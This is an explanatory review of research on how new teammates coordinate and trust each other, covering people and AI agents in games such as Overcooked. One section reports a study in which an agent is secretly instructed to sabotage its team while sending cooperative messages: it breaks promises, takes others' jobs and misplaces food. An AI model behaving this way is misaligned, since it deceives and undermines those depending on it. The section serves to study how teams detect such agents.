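In *Do we agree on who is playing the ball?* (Raue, Dreiskämper and Strauss, 2020), 29 doubles pairs of male club players watched 35 clips from a match between other people. Each clip stopped 80 milliseconds before an opponent hit the ball. The players sat apart and had three seconds to say whether they would take the ball if they were at the net. They also predicted what their partner would do at the net.

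A player's prediction matched his partner's answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The match rate was 70 percent for the easiest clips and 57 percent for the hardest. The pairs had played together for an average of five years, but agreement was not significantly higher among pairs with more years together or among players who thought they knew each other's abilities well.

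Would strangers have done worse? Raue and colleagues did not test any, but their pilot study of 20 similar players allows a rough estimate. If 80 percent of players say that the net player will take a particular ball, two players chosen at random will agree about it with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A similar calculation for all 35 clips gives an average of about 61 percent, which is no lower than the figure for regular partners. The comparison is inexact because the pilot players had no time limit. Still, most of what the partners shared seems to have been knowledge of tennis, which any club player would bring to a first match with a stranger.

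The clips may have missed some of what partners know about each other, because a player watching strangers on a screen cannot use the fact that his own partner is slow to turn or likes to poach at the net. *An Integrative Perspective on Interpersonal Coordination in Interactive Team Sports* (Steiner, Macquet and Seiler, 2017) describes a study of real doubles matches in which partners with similar expectations of each other's responses also adjusted their positions to each other better.

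Established teams can spend a lot of time building such expectations. In *"Getting on the same page"* (Ashford, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a professional rugby coach describes wanting all his players to understand their defense in the same way. He summed it up in three terms inspired by the lion on the club's badge: "block" for getting into position, "jaws" for trapping the attackers, and "bite" for the tackle. A group of players helped plan each week's training and explained the ideas to the rest of the squad, and they kept refining the system all season. A new team doesn't have a season to do this, but it might be able to learn a general habit of anticipating what others need.

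### Training naval teams to anticipate

Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, proposed that good teams switch to implicit coordination under stress. Members can ask for what they need when there is little to do, but when they are busy, each question interrupts somebody, so supplying information before anyone asks for it saves time.

Two theses from the US Naval Postgraduate School describe the experiment in detail. *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995) reports that 59 officers and one civilian formed 12 teams of five. They worked in a simulated combat information center, the room where a warship's crew tracks nearby ships and aircraft. Four members of each team identified contacts in the Arabian Gulf and advised the fifth, the tactical action officer, who decided how to respond. Many participants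 were students at the school, so although the teams were new, some members may already have known each other.

Every team did two exercises of about half an hour, one busy and one quieter, then had whatever training its group was assigned, and then did two more. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, describes the three groups, each of four teams:

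- The control group had no significant training.
- The second group learned to recognize signs of stress and to adapt by anticipating requests and helping overloaded colleagues. They watched videos of good and bad examples and practiced in the simulator.
- The third group had the same training, and its tactical action officers also gave the team a short assessment of the situation every three minutes.

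The officer's regularly stated assessments made implicit coordination easier. Once everyone knew how the officer saw the situation, they only had to report what didn't fit.

Trained observers rated performance and teamwork on scales from 1 to 7. The control teams hardly changed, while both trained groups improved. Green's statistics imply that, after adjusting for earlier scores, the best and worst groups finished about one point apart in performance. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 90 (*p* = 0.011).

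That probability makes the result look more certain than it is, because the analysis treated the two later exercises as independent evidence even though each of the 12 teams did both. The experiment also used different observers at its two sites. Green notes that it is better to use the same observers throughout and not tell them which training each team has had.

The theory predicts that the training helps most under stress, but the sources also disagree about whether it did. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) reports that it did. Green found no significant effect of stress, and the teams that had the training without the regular assessments improved more in the quiet exercises than in the busy ones, while only the teams with regular assessments improved equally in both.

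To find out whether teams had become better at anticipating, observers counted how often members passed on information and divided that by how often they asked for it. A team that passes on 30 pieces of information and makes 10 requests has an anticipation ratio of 3. Serfaty reports that trained teams anticipated more. Sperry compared the four best teams with the three worst, regardless of training, and found that the best teams shifted further toward offering information unasked. Butchibabu, Sparano-Huiban and colleagues (2016) cite several other experiments in which teams that anticipated each other's needs performed better. By contrast, crews with the synthetic drone pilot kept having to ask for information.

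### Watching the field instead

Teammates may not need shared knowledge when everyone can see what to do. In what Steiner and colleagues call the ecological perspective, players coordinate by responding to the same opportunities for action on the field, which the psychologist James Gibson called affordances. A clear path to a teammate affords a pass, and a defender standing in that path removes the affordance. The passer does not need to know anything about the teammate or even have a plan.

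Players do appear to use such openings. In a simulated three-on-three rugby task, the position of a gap in the defense influenced whether the ball carrier ran or passed, and who received the pass. In real soccer matches, passes depended on where teammates stood, how closely opponents marked them, and whether the path to them was open.

Teammates see the field from different positions and have different experience, and in interviews after matches they often describe the same moment differently. This is a problem for a theory that relies on shared understanding. The ecological account doesn't explain how players choose when they can see several good openings. It also doesn't help the two robots in the corridor, because nothing they can see favors left or right.

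Steiner and colleagues think that players use both what they learned in practice and what they see during play. In basketball's "give-and-go", a player passes and then runs to a new position to receive the ball back. Both players know the move from practice, but where the runner goes depends on where the defenders leave space.

Studies of experienced teams cannot easily separate the two accounts, because experienced players are good at reading the game and also know each other. An experiment would have to vary skill at reading the game and familiarity independently. Researchers could compare regular partners with equally skilled strangers, first when there is one obvious opening and then when there are two equally good ones. If players only respond to openings, strangers should do as well as partners in both cases. If they also rely on knowledge of each other, partners should do better when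 there are two openings. Researchers could also teach some pairs a plan that conflicts with the obvious opening and see whether they follow the plan or the opening.

The doubles study comes closest to this, and its results suggest that partners gain little from knowing each other. But it cannot show whether the players were responding to an opening or using knowledge that all tennis players share. The experiment in *Team coordination dynamics* compared teams that had stayed together with teams whose members had been mixed. The mixed teams adapted better when something unexpected disrupted the task.

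If the ecological account were largely right, skilled strangers could coordinate as soon as they saw the same field. Whether AI agents could do the same depends on whether the task gives them a shared view. Two robots in a kitchen can both see an empty pot, but the language models in the maze experiment could not see what their partner saw.

### Working out what kind of partner it is

Computer scientists often treat predicting a teammate as a classification problem. The agent has a list of partner types, each with a description of its behavior, and calculates which type best explains the partner's actions.

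Suppose one of the corridor robots has models of two types of partner and assigns them equal probability. Type A goes left 90 percent of the time, and type B goes left 30 percent of the time. The new partner goes left twice.

1. Each type starts with a probability of 0.5.
2. Type A would go left twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For type B, the probability is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
3. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.405 and 0.045.
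4. Dividing each by their total, 0.45, gives a probability of 0.9 for type A and 0.1 for type B.

This method is Bayes' rule. The robot can now predict the partner's next move by averaging over the two types. The probability that the partner goes left again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, so the robot should go left too.

| Partner's moves so far | Probability of type A | Probability that the next move is left |
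|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Left | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Left, left | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Left, left, right | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The robot learns quickly because it only has to work out which type on the list fits its partner. But if the partner isn't on the list, the robot can become very confident and still be wrong. Suppose the partner goes left 60 percent of the time, and after 50 meetings it has gone left 30 times and right 20 times. Bayes' rule then gives type B a probability of 99.7 percent, because B fits the record less badly than A does. The robot predicts that the partner will usually go right, so it goes right too and passes safely only 40 percent of the time. If it had ignored the types and counted the partner's moves, it would have gone left and passed safely 60 percent of the time.

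Counting is much less useful after only one or two meetings, when a newcomer most needs a prediction. A compromise is to add a vague third type that goes each way half the time. After those 50 meetings, the vague type would be far more probable than A or B, a sign that the partner's real type is missing from the list.

A robot can also be slow to adapt when its partner changes. Suppose a partner goes left eight times and then switches permanently to the right. By the time of the switch, the robot assigns a probability of more than 99.9 percent to the partner being type A, so it keeps going left until they have collided five times. Giving recent moves more weight shortens this delay, but it also makes the robot overreact to an occasional odd move.

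If the partner is adapting too, it may have no stable type to discover. Each robot chooses its next move based on the other's earlier moves, so both can be reacting to behavior that the other has already abandoned, like the corridor robots that kept swapping sides.

### A language model that classifies its partner

Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, used GPT-5 to identify partners in the cooking game Overcooked. They trained five partners. One favored putting onions in the pot, one fetching plates, and one serving. Another had a mixture of these preferences, and the fifth had no special preference. For each partner, they also trained an agent to be its ideal teammate.

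Each game lasted 400 steps. For the first 20, the newcomer played as if its partner were the type with no special preference, while the program recorded details such as how long the partner stood at the serving window. GPT-5 then compared this record with a summary of each type and five similar examples from earlier games. It named a type, and the newcomer played as that type's ideal teammate for the rest of the game.

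The table shows the average points in three kitchens and, in parentheses, how often each method identified the right type.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the type from the start | 188 | 272 | 188 |
| Logistic regression | 130 (96%) | 201 (69%) | 140 (81%) |
| Bayes' rule (PLASTIC) | 119 (81%) | 201 (69%) | 134 (58%) |
| GPT-5 with examples (ReCollab) | 121 (92%) | 182 (77%) | 146 (96%) |
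| GPT-5 without examples | 103 (66%) | 150 (39%) | 66 (35%) |
| Never adapts | 46 | 190 | 44 |

Adapting to the partner clearly helped in two of the three kitchens, and the examples helped GPT-5 a great deal. But logistic regression, a simple statistical method, earned more points than ReCollab in two of the three kitchens. The differences between the three best methods may be due to chance, since each average comes from only five runs, which often varied by 20 points or more.

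Identifying the partner correctly didn't guarantee a good score. In Asymmetric Advantage, ReCollab identified the partner's type correctly more often than the two older methods, yet it scored lower than both, and slightly lower than an agent that never adapted. Some mistakes may lower the score more than others. ReCollab also couldn't correct a mistake, because it chose a type after 20 steps and never changed it. In Coordination Ring, waiting longer before choosing lowered the score, because the pair spent more of the game working together badly.

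### Knowing what a partner is doing and acting on it

An agent may identify its partner's behavior correctly and still fail to adjust its own. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. They used cooking games in which a language model chose the agent's next job, such as chopping or washing plates, and a simpler program carried it out. If the partner starts washing plates while the agent is on its way to do the same, the agent should stop and do something else.

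Their agent uses Bayes' rule to estimate the partner's current job instead of a permanent type. For each job on a fixed list, it calculates how likely the partner's recent moves would be if the partner were doing that job. Because the partner's way of choosing moves is unknown, the agent assumes that the partner would move as it would itself. If the partner does something very unlikely for its estimated job, the agent may interrupt its own work and prompt the language model for a new plan. To avoid overreacting, it does this only if its earlier estimate was confident and stable and it has not just changed plans.

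Goel and colleagues compared its performance in an open kitchen with that of ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that does not revise its view of the partner in this way.

| | ProAgent | Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the partner's job correctly | 78% | 79% |
| Did something unhelpful despite a correct estimate | 41% | 20% |
| Both players did the same job | 30% | 15% |
| Chose a helpful job within three steps of a surprise | 39% | 66% |

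The two agents were equally good at recognizing what their partner was doing, but the Bayesian agent used that information much better. The improvement was smaller in a ring-shaped kitchen and very small in the kitchen where the players depended on each other most.

In the open kitchen, the Bayesian agent averaged 1,533 points with partners that preferred plating and washing, more than double ProAgent's 732. But a version of the Bayesian agent that didn't estimate anything about its partner scored 1,080, so other differences from ProAgent account for over 40 percent of the gain. With partners that preferred chopping and filling pots, the Bayesian agent scored 337 and ProAgent 388, but the scores varied too much for this difference to mean much.

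Its clearest advantage was that it made fewer new plans, which saves time and money because each one requires a call to a language model. In the open kitchen with the plating and washing partners, it interrupted its plan about twice per game. An agent that made a new plan every ten steps did so 43 times and scored about the same.

Agents that had learned to play by trial and error still did better in most settings. At least one of the two tested, GAMMA and TALENTS (the adaptive agent from the earlier experiment with 119 people), beat the language-model agents in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. Goel and colleagues blame the language model's planning, but replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 made little difference. The models that did well at Overcooked V2 in late 2026 are newer still and might plan better, though they planned before the game started.

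### How new were the partners?

The transfer test calls for unfamiliar partners, but ReCollab's were not really unfamiliar. It tested the agent with the same five partners that had supplied the summaries and examples, and the agent had a teammate strategy trained for each one. Only the games were new. The agent's task was like that of a first officer who has practiced with five captains and has to work out which one is in the cockpit today.

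Goel and colleagues provide better evidence, because the language model had not trained with its 12 partners. But all 12 were trained by one method and differed only in which kitchen jobs they preferred. The researchers also wrote the agent's list of jobs by hand for the same game, and they name this fixed list as a major limitation. None of the partners was a person or another language model, and the study did not test what happens when a partner does something that isn't on the list. The corridor example suggests that the agent could then settle confidently on the wrong job.

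Both studies also used versions of Overcooked, the game in which explicit models of partners helped most in the *JaxAHT* experiments. So there is some evidence that predicting a partner helps AI agents, but it comes from a favorable game and from partners whose behavior the researchers could largely describe beforehand. A harder test would use partners that another group built by a different method, and the agent's developers would see no examples of those partners' play before the test began.

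## When should new teammates trust each other?

People often trust new teammates quickly because of their roles, which is called swift trust. Soldiers describe this as normal, but researchers have rarely measured whether teams that trust quickly perform better. For AI agents, the best evidence is about suspicion. Teams of agents with no bad member got about a third less done when researchers told them to work out who was causing problems.

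### Trust before evidence

Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, set out to explain how strangers can work together as though they already trusted each other. The theory of swift trust that grew out of their work has three premises:

1. People judge a new teammate by category, above all by role, because they have no time to collect evidence about the person. A surgeon doesn't test a new anesthetist, because the hospital has already done so.
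2. People act as if trust were already there. This can be self-fulfilling, since those who receive trust often return it.
3. People adjust their trust as they see how the teammate performs.

A Norwegian rescue illustrates the first two. On July 22, 2011, police were crossing to the island of Utøya, where a terrorist was shooting people at a youth camp, when their dinghy's engine failed. *Effective Cooperation Between Strangers in Unexpected and Dangerous Situations* (Olsen, 2018) describes how a local couple in a pleasure boat took four officers aboard after a short conversation. They sped to a landing place that the boat's owner chose. The terrorist had also dressed as a police officer, so a uniform alone was poor evidence that someone was one.

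The third premise is the weakest. *Swift trust* (Thompson, 2014), a review for Canada's defense research agency, reports that in the 1996 theory, people under time pressure look for signs that their first judgment was right. They overlook small lapses, but a serious one can destroy trust, which is then harder to repair than it was to give. If so, people may revise their trust too late. Time pressure can also produce swift *distrust* of someone whose role has a bad reputation.

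According to the same theory, swift trust works best when teammates depend on each other moderately. Teammates who hardly depend on each other don't need it, and complete dependence leaves "too little data for too high stakes." That makes swift trust doubtful in an airline cockpit, where each pilot's life depends on the other. Pilots may still manage to trust each other quickly because a license and regular tests supply the missing data.

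*How to create trust quickly* (Kroeger, Racko and Burchell, 2021) compares seven possible sources of swift trust, using a survey of 172 project managers. Sources related to the team's composition had the strongest effects. Reputation and institutional information had much weaker effects, and what people did to build trust was largely irrelevant. This casts some doubt on the second premise, because acting "as if" appears to be one of the things people do to build trust. But the managers were describing their own trust, and they may not notice everything that produces it.

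### What soldiers did and what they reported

Ben-Shalom, Lehrer and Ben-Ari (2005) observed Israeli combat units during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000 for their paper *Cohesion during military operations*. The army was assembling forces for short periods from parts of other units, often from different branches and with no shared background. The researchers concluded that the fighting power of these "instant units" had not suffered, and they attributed much of this to swift trust. Their conclusion contradicted a long-held assumption among military researchers that soldiers fight well because they have lived and trained together.

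That conclusion is the observers' judgment. Observation can't show how the same soldiers would have fought in their usual units, or whether trust was the reason they fought well. Orders, common training and a shared enemy could also hold a temporary force together.

According to Olsen, soldiers first judged each other by the reputations of the categories they belonged to, as the theory predicts, but this was not enough to secure cooperation. So they also looked for easily obtained evidence of competence rather than simply presuming trust until problems arose. Commanders asked newcomers what they could do, and even the way a tank commander parked his tanks served as a test. If the tanks were well placed, the others might rely on him for something more sensitive.

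Knowing someone's role helps less if you don't know what the role involves. Thompson describes interviews with Canadian soldiers and civilian officials who worked together in Afghanistan. Some soldiers assumed the civilians lacked expertise because they were young, and some civilians didn't know how educated the officers were. The civilians felt they had to prove their competence before the soldiers would listen, so a job title from another organization evidently did little to earn trust.

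Hyllengren, Larsson and colleagues (2011), in *Swift trust in leaders in temporary military groups*, asked 591 Norwegian and Swedish officers and cadets what makes them trust a new leader quickly, or fail to. The answers fell into two broad categories: the leader's personal qualities, such as emotional stability, and how the leader treats people, such as by encouraging involvement and creativity. The second category was more strongly linked to ratings of the group's performance.

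All the data in that study, including the performance ratings, came from a questionnaire. Someone who remembers a leader fondly will probably remember the group as successful too. Olsen, one of the researchers, later called leadership the most important factor in swift trust, but a questionnaire about trust in leaders can't establish that.

A randomized experiment gives firmer evidence about what earns trust, though not about whether that trust is deserved. In *Trust After Just 45 Seconds?* (2020), 280 adults, mostly students, watched a short video of a first responder at a car accident. The responder was either directive or consultative, and either calm or agitated. On a seven-point scale, trust was about 5.3 for the calm, directive responder and between 3.8 and 4.3 for the other three.

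This seems to contradict the officers, who valued leaders who involve others. The researchers suggest that experienced people may want to be consulted, while bystanders want instructions. But the videos were designed to be identical apart from the responder's manner, so viewers were basing their trust on manner alone. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether that trust was accurate.

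People may look harder for competence when they are in real danger. Olsen describes research on US soldiers in Iraq, who valued friendly leaders in peacetime but cared much more about military skill once combat began. One soldier said of his squad leader, "I don't like the guy," but admired him anyway.

### Liking a copilot and flying well with one

A study of pilots supports that soldier's distinction. It separated rapport into three parts: how much two pilots liked each other, how positive they felt, and how coordinated, or in sync, they felt. According to Kellogg Insight's *A Key Ingredient for Making Teams Soar* (2026), 41 pilots flew 203 simulator sessions in 38 pairings. After each session, the pilots rated all three parts, and an instructor scored the crew from 1 to 4.

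All three correlated with better scores, but when the researchers analyzed them together, only coordination significantly predicted performance. (Michigan Ross' *The Science of Sync* credits all three in its opening, but its account of the results agrees with Kellogg Insight's.) Pilots who liked their partner and felt positive thought they had flown better, but the instructors did not always agree.

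The pilots also rated their own coordination after landing, so a smooth flight may have made them feel in sync, rather than being in sync making the flight smooth. Most of the crews were not new either, since the 38 pairings had 203 sessions, an average of more than five each.

The researchers then compared videos of the ten landings with the highest coordination ratings and the ten with the lowest. Pilots who felt in sync talked more and in more complex patterns, with more commands, observations, suggestions and laughter. But in Zijlstra and colleagues' study of 18 new crews, the effective crews did not make significantly more remarks than the others. The two results are compatible because the researchers here grouped landings by how the pilots felt, while Zijlstra and colleagues grouped crews by how well they flew. A pleasant first conversation is therefore weak evidence that a new teammate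 will be good to work with.

### Can a new team tell how it is doing?

To adjust their trust, teammates need to notice when the team is working badly. The doctors in the Basel resuscitation trial did not notice; their ratings of their own performance were unrelated to how well they had done.

Hautz, Oberholzer and colleagues (2020) got a more encouraging result in *An observational study of self-monitoring in ad hoc health care teams*. They formed 22 teams at random from the staff of one Swiss emergency room and interrupted a training exercise with a simulated cardiac arrest. The patient was dangerously cold, which calls for unusual treatment. Right afterward, 115 doctors and nurses rated their confidence in their team's teamwork, and outside experts rated that teamwork from video.

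Members' ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.57 to 0.63, depending on the scale. For team leaders, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.45, and neither was statistically significant. Hautz and colleagues conclude that members seem to judge teamwork better than leaders do, perhaps because leaders are too busy to watch.

The evidence for a difference is weak. With so few leaders, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.75, a range that includes the members' figures. The leaders' correlations also seem inconsistent. Older leaders rated their teams higher (a correlation of 0.65), while the experts rated older leaders' teams lower (−0.47). If both figures describe the same leaders, the correlation between leaders' and experts' ratings can't exceed 0.36, but the article reports 0.45. At least one of the three figures is probably wrong, unless they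 cover different leaders because of missing answers.

The members' result may differ from the Basel one because colleagues from one emergency room know what good teamwork there looks like. They were also rating teamwork rather than treatment, and a team can cooperate well on the wrong plan. Only 9 of the 22 teams called for the machine that the cold patient needed. Asking every member right after the event is still a sensible precaution, since it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the leader's view alone.

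### A bad apple in the kitchen

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested whether AI agents can judge each other. Teams of four agents played a version of Overcooked, trying to serve as many soups as possible in three minutes. Two agents fetched ingredients, one chopped, and one cooked and served. They could chat while they worked, and all four used the same model, GPT-5.4 mini.

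In three-quarters of the 720 games, the agent that fetched tomatoes had hidden instructions to misbehave in about 30 percent of its steps. It did so in one of three ways:

- promising one thing and doing another;
- taking over its teammates' jobs;
- leaving food on inconvenient tables.

Its messages stayed cooperative, and nothing its teammates wrote could change what it did. They could only work around it.

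A teammate aimed a correction at the misaligned agent in 88 to 97 percent of games, depending on the kind of misbehavior. Heo and colleagues treat this as nearly universal detection, which overstates the evidence. The agents' instructions told them to address a specific player by name whenever they raised a problem. The researchers also coded messages only from teams with a misaligned member, so we don't know how often agents corrected a tomato fetcher who was doing nothing wrong.

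Naming the agent often achieved little. When it was misplacing food, teammates named it in 97 percent of games, but only 31 percent had a message that both named it and described what had gone wrong. In 64 of those 90 games, agents repeated the same request without adding new information. Teams coped better with broken promises, which are easy to check against what is in the pot. In nearly half of the corrections for broken promises, a teammate announced that it would do the job itself.

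Heo and colleagues conclude that a team recovers when one message identifies both the agent at fault and the problem. But games with such a message averaged only 0.2 to 0.5 more soups than games in which someone had at least named the agent. Misplaced food also makes a team walk more, regardless of what anyone says about it.

### The price of suspicion

The same experiment varied how suspicious the agents were. Mild instructions told them to point out bottlenecks and ask the relevant player about them. Strong instructions also told them to identify who was causing the trouble and confront that player. The paper gives two different sets of averages for the mild instructions, so the table shows both.

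| Misaligned member | Soups, mild (main comparison) | Soups, mild (other results) | Soups, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Breaks promises | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Takes others' jobs | 5.0 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces food | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

In both sets of results, suspicion clearly hurt teams that were working properly. Agents took ordinary delays as a sign that a teammate was failing, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. Thompson writes that people, too, spend a great deal of time and energy watching each other when trust is missing. The benefit of suspicion is less certain. In the main comparison, strong instructions rescued teams whose food was going astray, but in the other results they made almost no difference.

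These scores allow a rough answer to the question of when to be suspicious. Let *p* be the share of teams with a member who misplaces food. In the main comparison, suspicion costs each sound team 3.0 soups and gains each affected team 2.1, so it pays off on average only if

2.1*p* > 3.0(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 0.59. With the other set of scores, it would have to be about 0.96. Teams should therefore start with trust unless bad members are very common.

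Losing a soup does little harm, however. If suspicion prevented 100 times as much harm in each affected team, for example by stopping an agent from deleting a company's records, it would do more good than harm if at least about 1.4 percent of teams had a bad member. How much a new teammate should have to prove depends at least as much on the damage it could do as on how likely it is to be unreliable.

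### What could do the job of a license?

Swift trust carries over only partly to AI agents. It appears to help people get started, although most of the evidence is self-reported. Sound teams of AI agents also did better with less suspicion, but their members were copies of one model, not unfamiliar partners. It is harder to tell whether AI agents can meet the preconditions for swift trust, because they have no real equivalent of credentials such as a pilot's license.

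A license works because people who have one skill usually have related ones. Someone who can land an airliner in a crosswind can almost certainly read a checklist. An AI agent's strengths may be much more uneven. For example, GPT-6 Astra's programs were excellent partners in Overcooked V2 but poor ones for the Hanabi bot. A new version can also change an agent's abilities overnight, sometimes for the worse, as with GPT-5.6 Sol in the cat and dog game. An agent's manner is no guide either, because a language model can sound calm and directive when it is wrong.

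Verified identity could help new teammates decide when to trust each other. A signed agent card helps protect against impostors, like the man in police uniform at Utøya, but its main value is to connect an agent to a record.

An agent's test record is somewhat like a pilot's license. To be worth trusting, it would have to show how that exact version of the agent performed on the same kind of task, with partners from other developers as well as copies of itself. Someone independent would also have to run the tests, as aviation authorities do for pilots.

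A short trial task can fill gaps in the record, much as parking the tanks did. We can use Heo and colleagues' figures to estimate roughly how long it should be. Their misaligned agents broke the rules in about 30 percent of relevant steps, while sound agents appeared to do so in about 6.5 percent, through ordinary confusion. If each step is independent, a trial would work as follows.

| Length of trial | Reject after | Misaligned agents rejected | Sound agents rejected |
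|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1 violation | 97% | 49% |
| 10 steps | 2 violations | 85% | 13% |
| 20 steps | 4 violations | 89% | 4% |

Rejecting an agent for a single mistake would exclude half of the sound ones. A twenty-step trial that tolerates some mistakes works much better, and may take fast agents only a minute or two. The calculation assumes that an agent behaves the same way during the trial and afterward, and that someone can recognize a violation. In the kitchen, the teammates took much longer to notice misplaced food than broken promises, so a trial has to last until the agent's work reaches whoever depends on it.

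## Can the ability to work with strangers be trained?

Some people seem to improve whatever team they join, by more than their skill at the task explains. Training helps teams of people work together, but there is little evidence that trained people keep the benefit when their teammates change. The evidence is better for AI agents. Agents that practice with varied partners, on varied tasks or both cooperate better with new partners, at least in small games.

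### People who improve every team

*Team Players* (Weidmann and Deming, 2021) looked for such people with an experiment much like the standard test of ad hoc agents, which grades a candidate by the results of the many teams it joins. First, 255 people worked alone on three kinds of problem: completing patterns of shapes, finding the peak of a hidden mathematical function by guessing, and memorizing words, pictures and stories. They then worked on similar problems in randomly assigned groups of three, and each person joined three or four groups over two visits about 11 days apart.

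The researchers predicted each group's score from its members' individual scores, then averaged the surplus or shortfall over all of a person's groups. Suppose one woman's four groups should score 50, 55, 48 and 52, and they actually score 54, 57, 51 and 55. Her average surplus is

(4 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 3.

Any one of those surpluses could be due to her teammates, but her teammates mostly changed from group to group. (People, unlike software agents, can't take turns in an identical team, because their teammates remember the last attempt. Weidmann and Deming therefore had to adjust for skill statistically.)

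In this study, a team player is someone with a consistent surplus. Someone one standard deviation above average on this measure raised a group's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 percent as much as a similar advantage in task skill. Chance alone would produce an effect this large about one time in 40 (*p* = 0.026).

The only predictor of who was a team player was a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and the correlation was weak (0.16). IQ, age, gender, education and personality did not predict it. Team players may help partly by getting others to try harder. In most groups, each member memorized different material, so teammates could not help each other remember it. People still remembered slightly more when their teammates had done well on the eye test.

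Weidmann and Deming also tested whether team players helped with a new kind of problem, breaking a code. They describe the result as confirming the effect, but their planned test was not significant (*p* = 0.185). Groups with at least one strong team player did significantly better, but that was not the planned test. With only 85 groups, the study could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

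### Team players in an online game

*What Drives Team Success?* looked for the same effect in 1.6 million team matches of Age of Empires 2, a strategy game in which players gather resources and fight battles. For half the matches, the researchers predicted who would win from the players' solo ratings, speed and experience. They calculated each player's average surplus, as Weidmann and Deming had done, and tested whether it predicted results in the other half.

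A team with an advantage of one standard deviation in this measure had 54 percent higher odds of winning, which raises its chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50 to about 61 percent. Skill mattered about twice as much. Team players made more difference in larger teams and in teams whose members had often played together, so their ability is not specific to working with strangers.

This is stronger evidence of a lasting difference between people than a few hours in a laboratory can provide, but the difference may not be social skill, which the researchers did not measure. The game matches players by their team ratings, while the study measured skill mainly by solo ratings. Someone who neglects solo matches may have a solo rating that understates their skill, and would then look like a team player just by playing as well as usual. The estimated benefit of team players grew by about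 three-quarters when the researchers added skill to the model, which is what we would expect if many team players had solo ratings that were too low.

Neither study tried to train anyone to be a team player. Finding people who already are would take an employer a long time, since the game study needed about 25 matches per player for a reliable estimate, and only 23 percent of players had that many.

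### What training does for teams of people

*The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 51 articles that compared trained teams with untrained ones. It excluded training that also taught the technical side of the job.

Training improved performance by 0.92 standard deviations on average. That figure depends heavily on a few extreme results, one of which was an improvement of almost six standard deviations. Without the outliers, the average was 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained team would then do better than about 72 percent of untrained teams. The effect on teamwork itself was similar, at 0.55. (The naval experiment on anticipating teammates' needs appears to be in the analysis twice, once as Entin and Serfaty's article and once as Green's thesis, but this hardly changes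 an average of so many results.)

McEwan and colleagues advise against relying on lectures. Workshops (effect size 0.50), reviews of the team's own work (0.64) and simulations (0.78) all significantly improved teamwork, but lectures did not (0.19). Practice is probably better than listening, but only four of the interventions that measured teamwork used lectures, and the differences among the four methods could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). Lectures did improve performance (0.41).

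Training clearly helped new teams, improving their teamwork by 0.67 and their performance by 0.54. But McEwan and colleagues did not analyze what happens when trained people move to another team. People who train together may learn a general habit, such as offering information before anyone asks for it, or they may mostly learn about each other. Only the general habit would help them with strangers. Researchers could distinguish the two by training people in one team and then testing them in another with untrained teammates.

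### Learning other jobs and changing partners

Cross-training, in which team members learn each other's jobs, seems likely to help people work with strangers. A navigator who has tried the pilot's job has some idea what any pilot needs to know, including one they have just met.

McEwan and colleagues' analysis includes a 1996 experiment on cross-training by Volpe and colleagues. Trained teams did better by 0.45 standard deviations in teamwork, which was only just significant (*p* = 0.049), and by 0.88 in performance. The performance figure may be too high, because the midpoint of its published confidence interval (0.28 to 1.12) is 0.70.

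Changing partners during training may also help. In *Team coordination dynamics*, the mixed teams handled disruption better, which suggests that practice with fixed partners builds smooth routines but makes teams somewhat less flexible. One experiment can't show how common this tradeoff is among people, but AI researchers have measured a similar one directly.

### How an agent practices for strangers

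Most methods of training an agent for unfamiliar partners have three steps:

1. Build a set of practice partners that behave in different ways.
2. Let the agent learn by trial and error with partners drawn from this set, so that it finds the behavior that scores best on average. Researchers call this a best response to the set.
3. Test the agent with other partners, which took no part in its training.

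Suppose one of the corridor robots practices equally with partners that swerve left and partners that swerve right. If both robots must choose at the same instant, it can't average more than 0.5, however long it trains. But if it can wait to see which way its partner goes, and loses 0.1 for the delay, it scores 0.9 with either kind. The robot therefore scores higher in varied practice if it learns to wait. So varied partners are most useful when an agent can observe its partner before it commits to a move.

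Other-play, the method that shuffles the interchangeable levers, was an early way of varying the partner. It needs only one other agent, but the developer must know which options are interchangeable.

Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced, doesn't need that knowledge. It trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and keeps copies from early, middle and late in their training. The new agent then practices with all the copies. The different starting points give the partners varied habits, and the early copies are unskilled partners.

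### Which partners are worth practicing with?

Practice partners trained from different starting points may still be too similar. In *PopGen* (2026), agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored zero with their worst test partner in two of the four games. Training with more diverse partners raised the average score with unfamiliar partners, though the gains leveled off beyond four practice partners.

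But Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot*, got the opposite result in Overcooked. Their method produced the most varied partners of all the methods they compared, but agents that practiced with those partners coordinated worse with strangers. They tried several measures of diversity and concluded that diversity poorly predicts how well the trained agent will do.

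Both results make sense if only some differences between partners are useful. Practicing with a cook who walks in circles before fetching each onion, for example, may teach an agent nothing about sharing a kitchen with anyone else.

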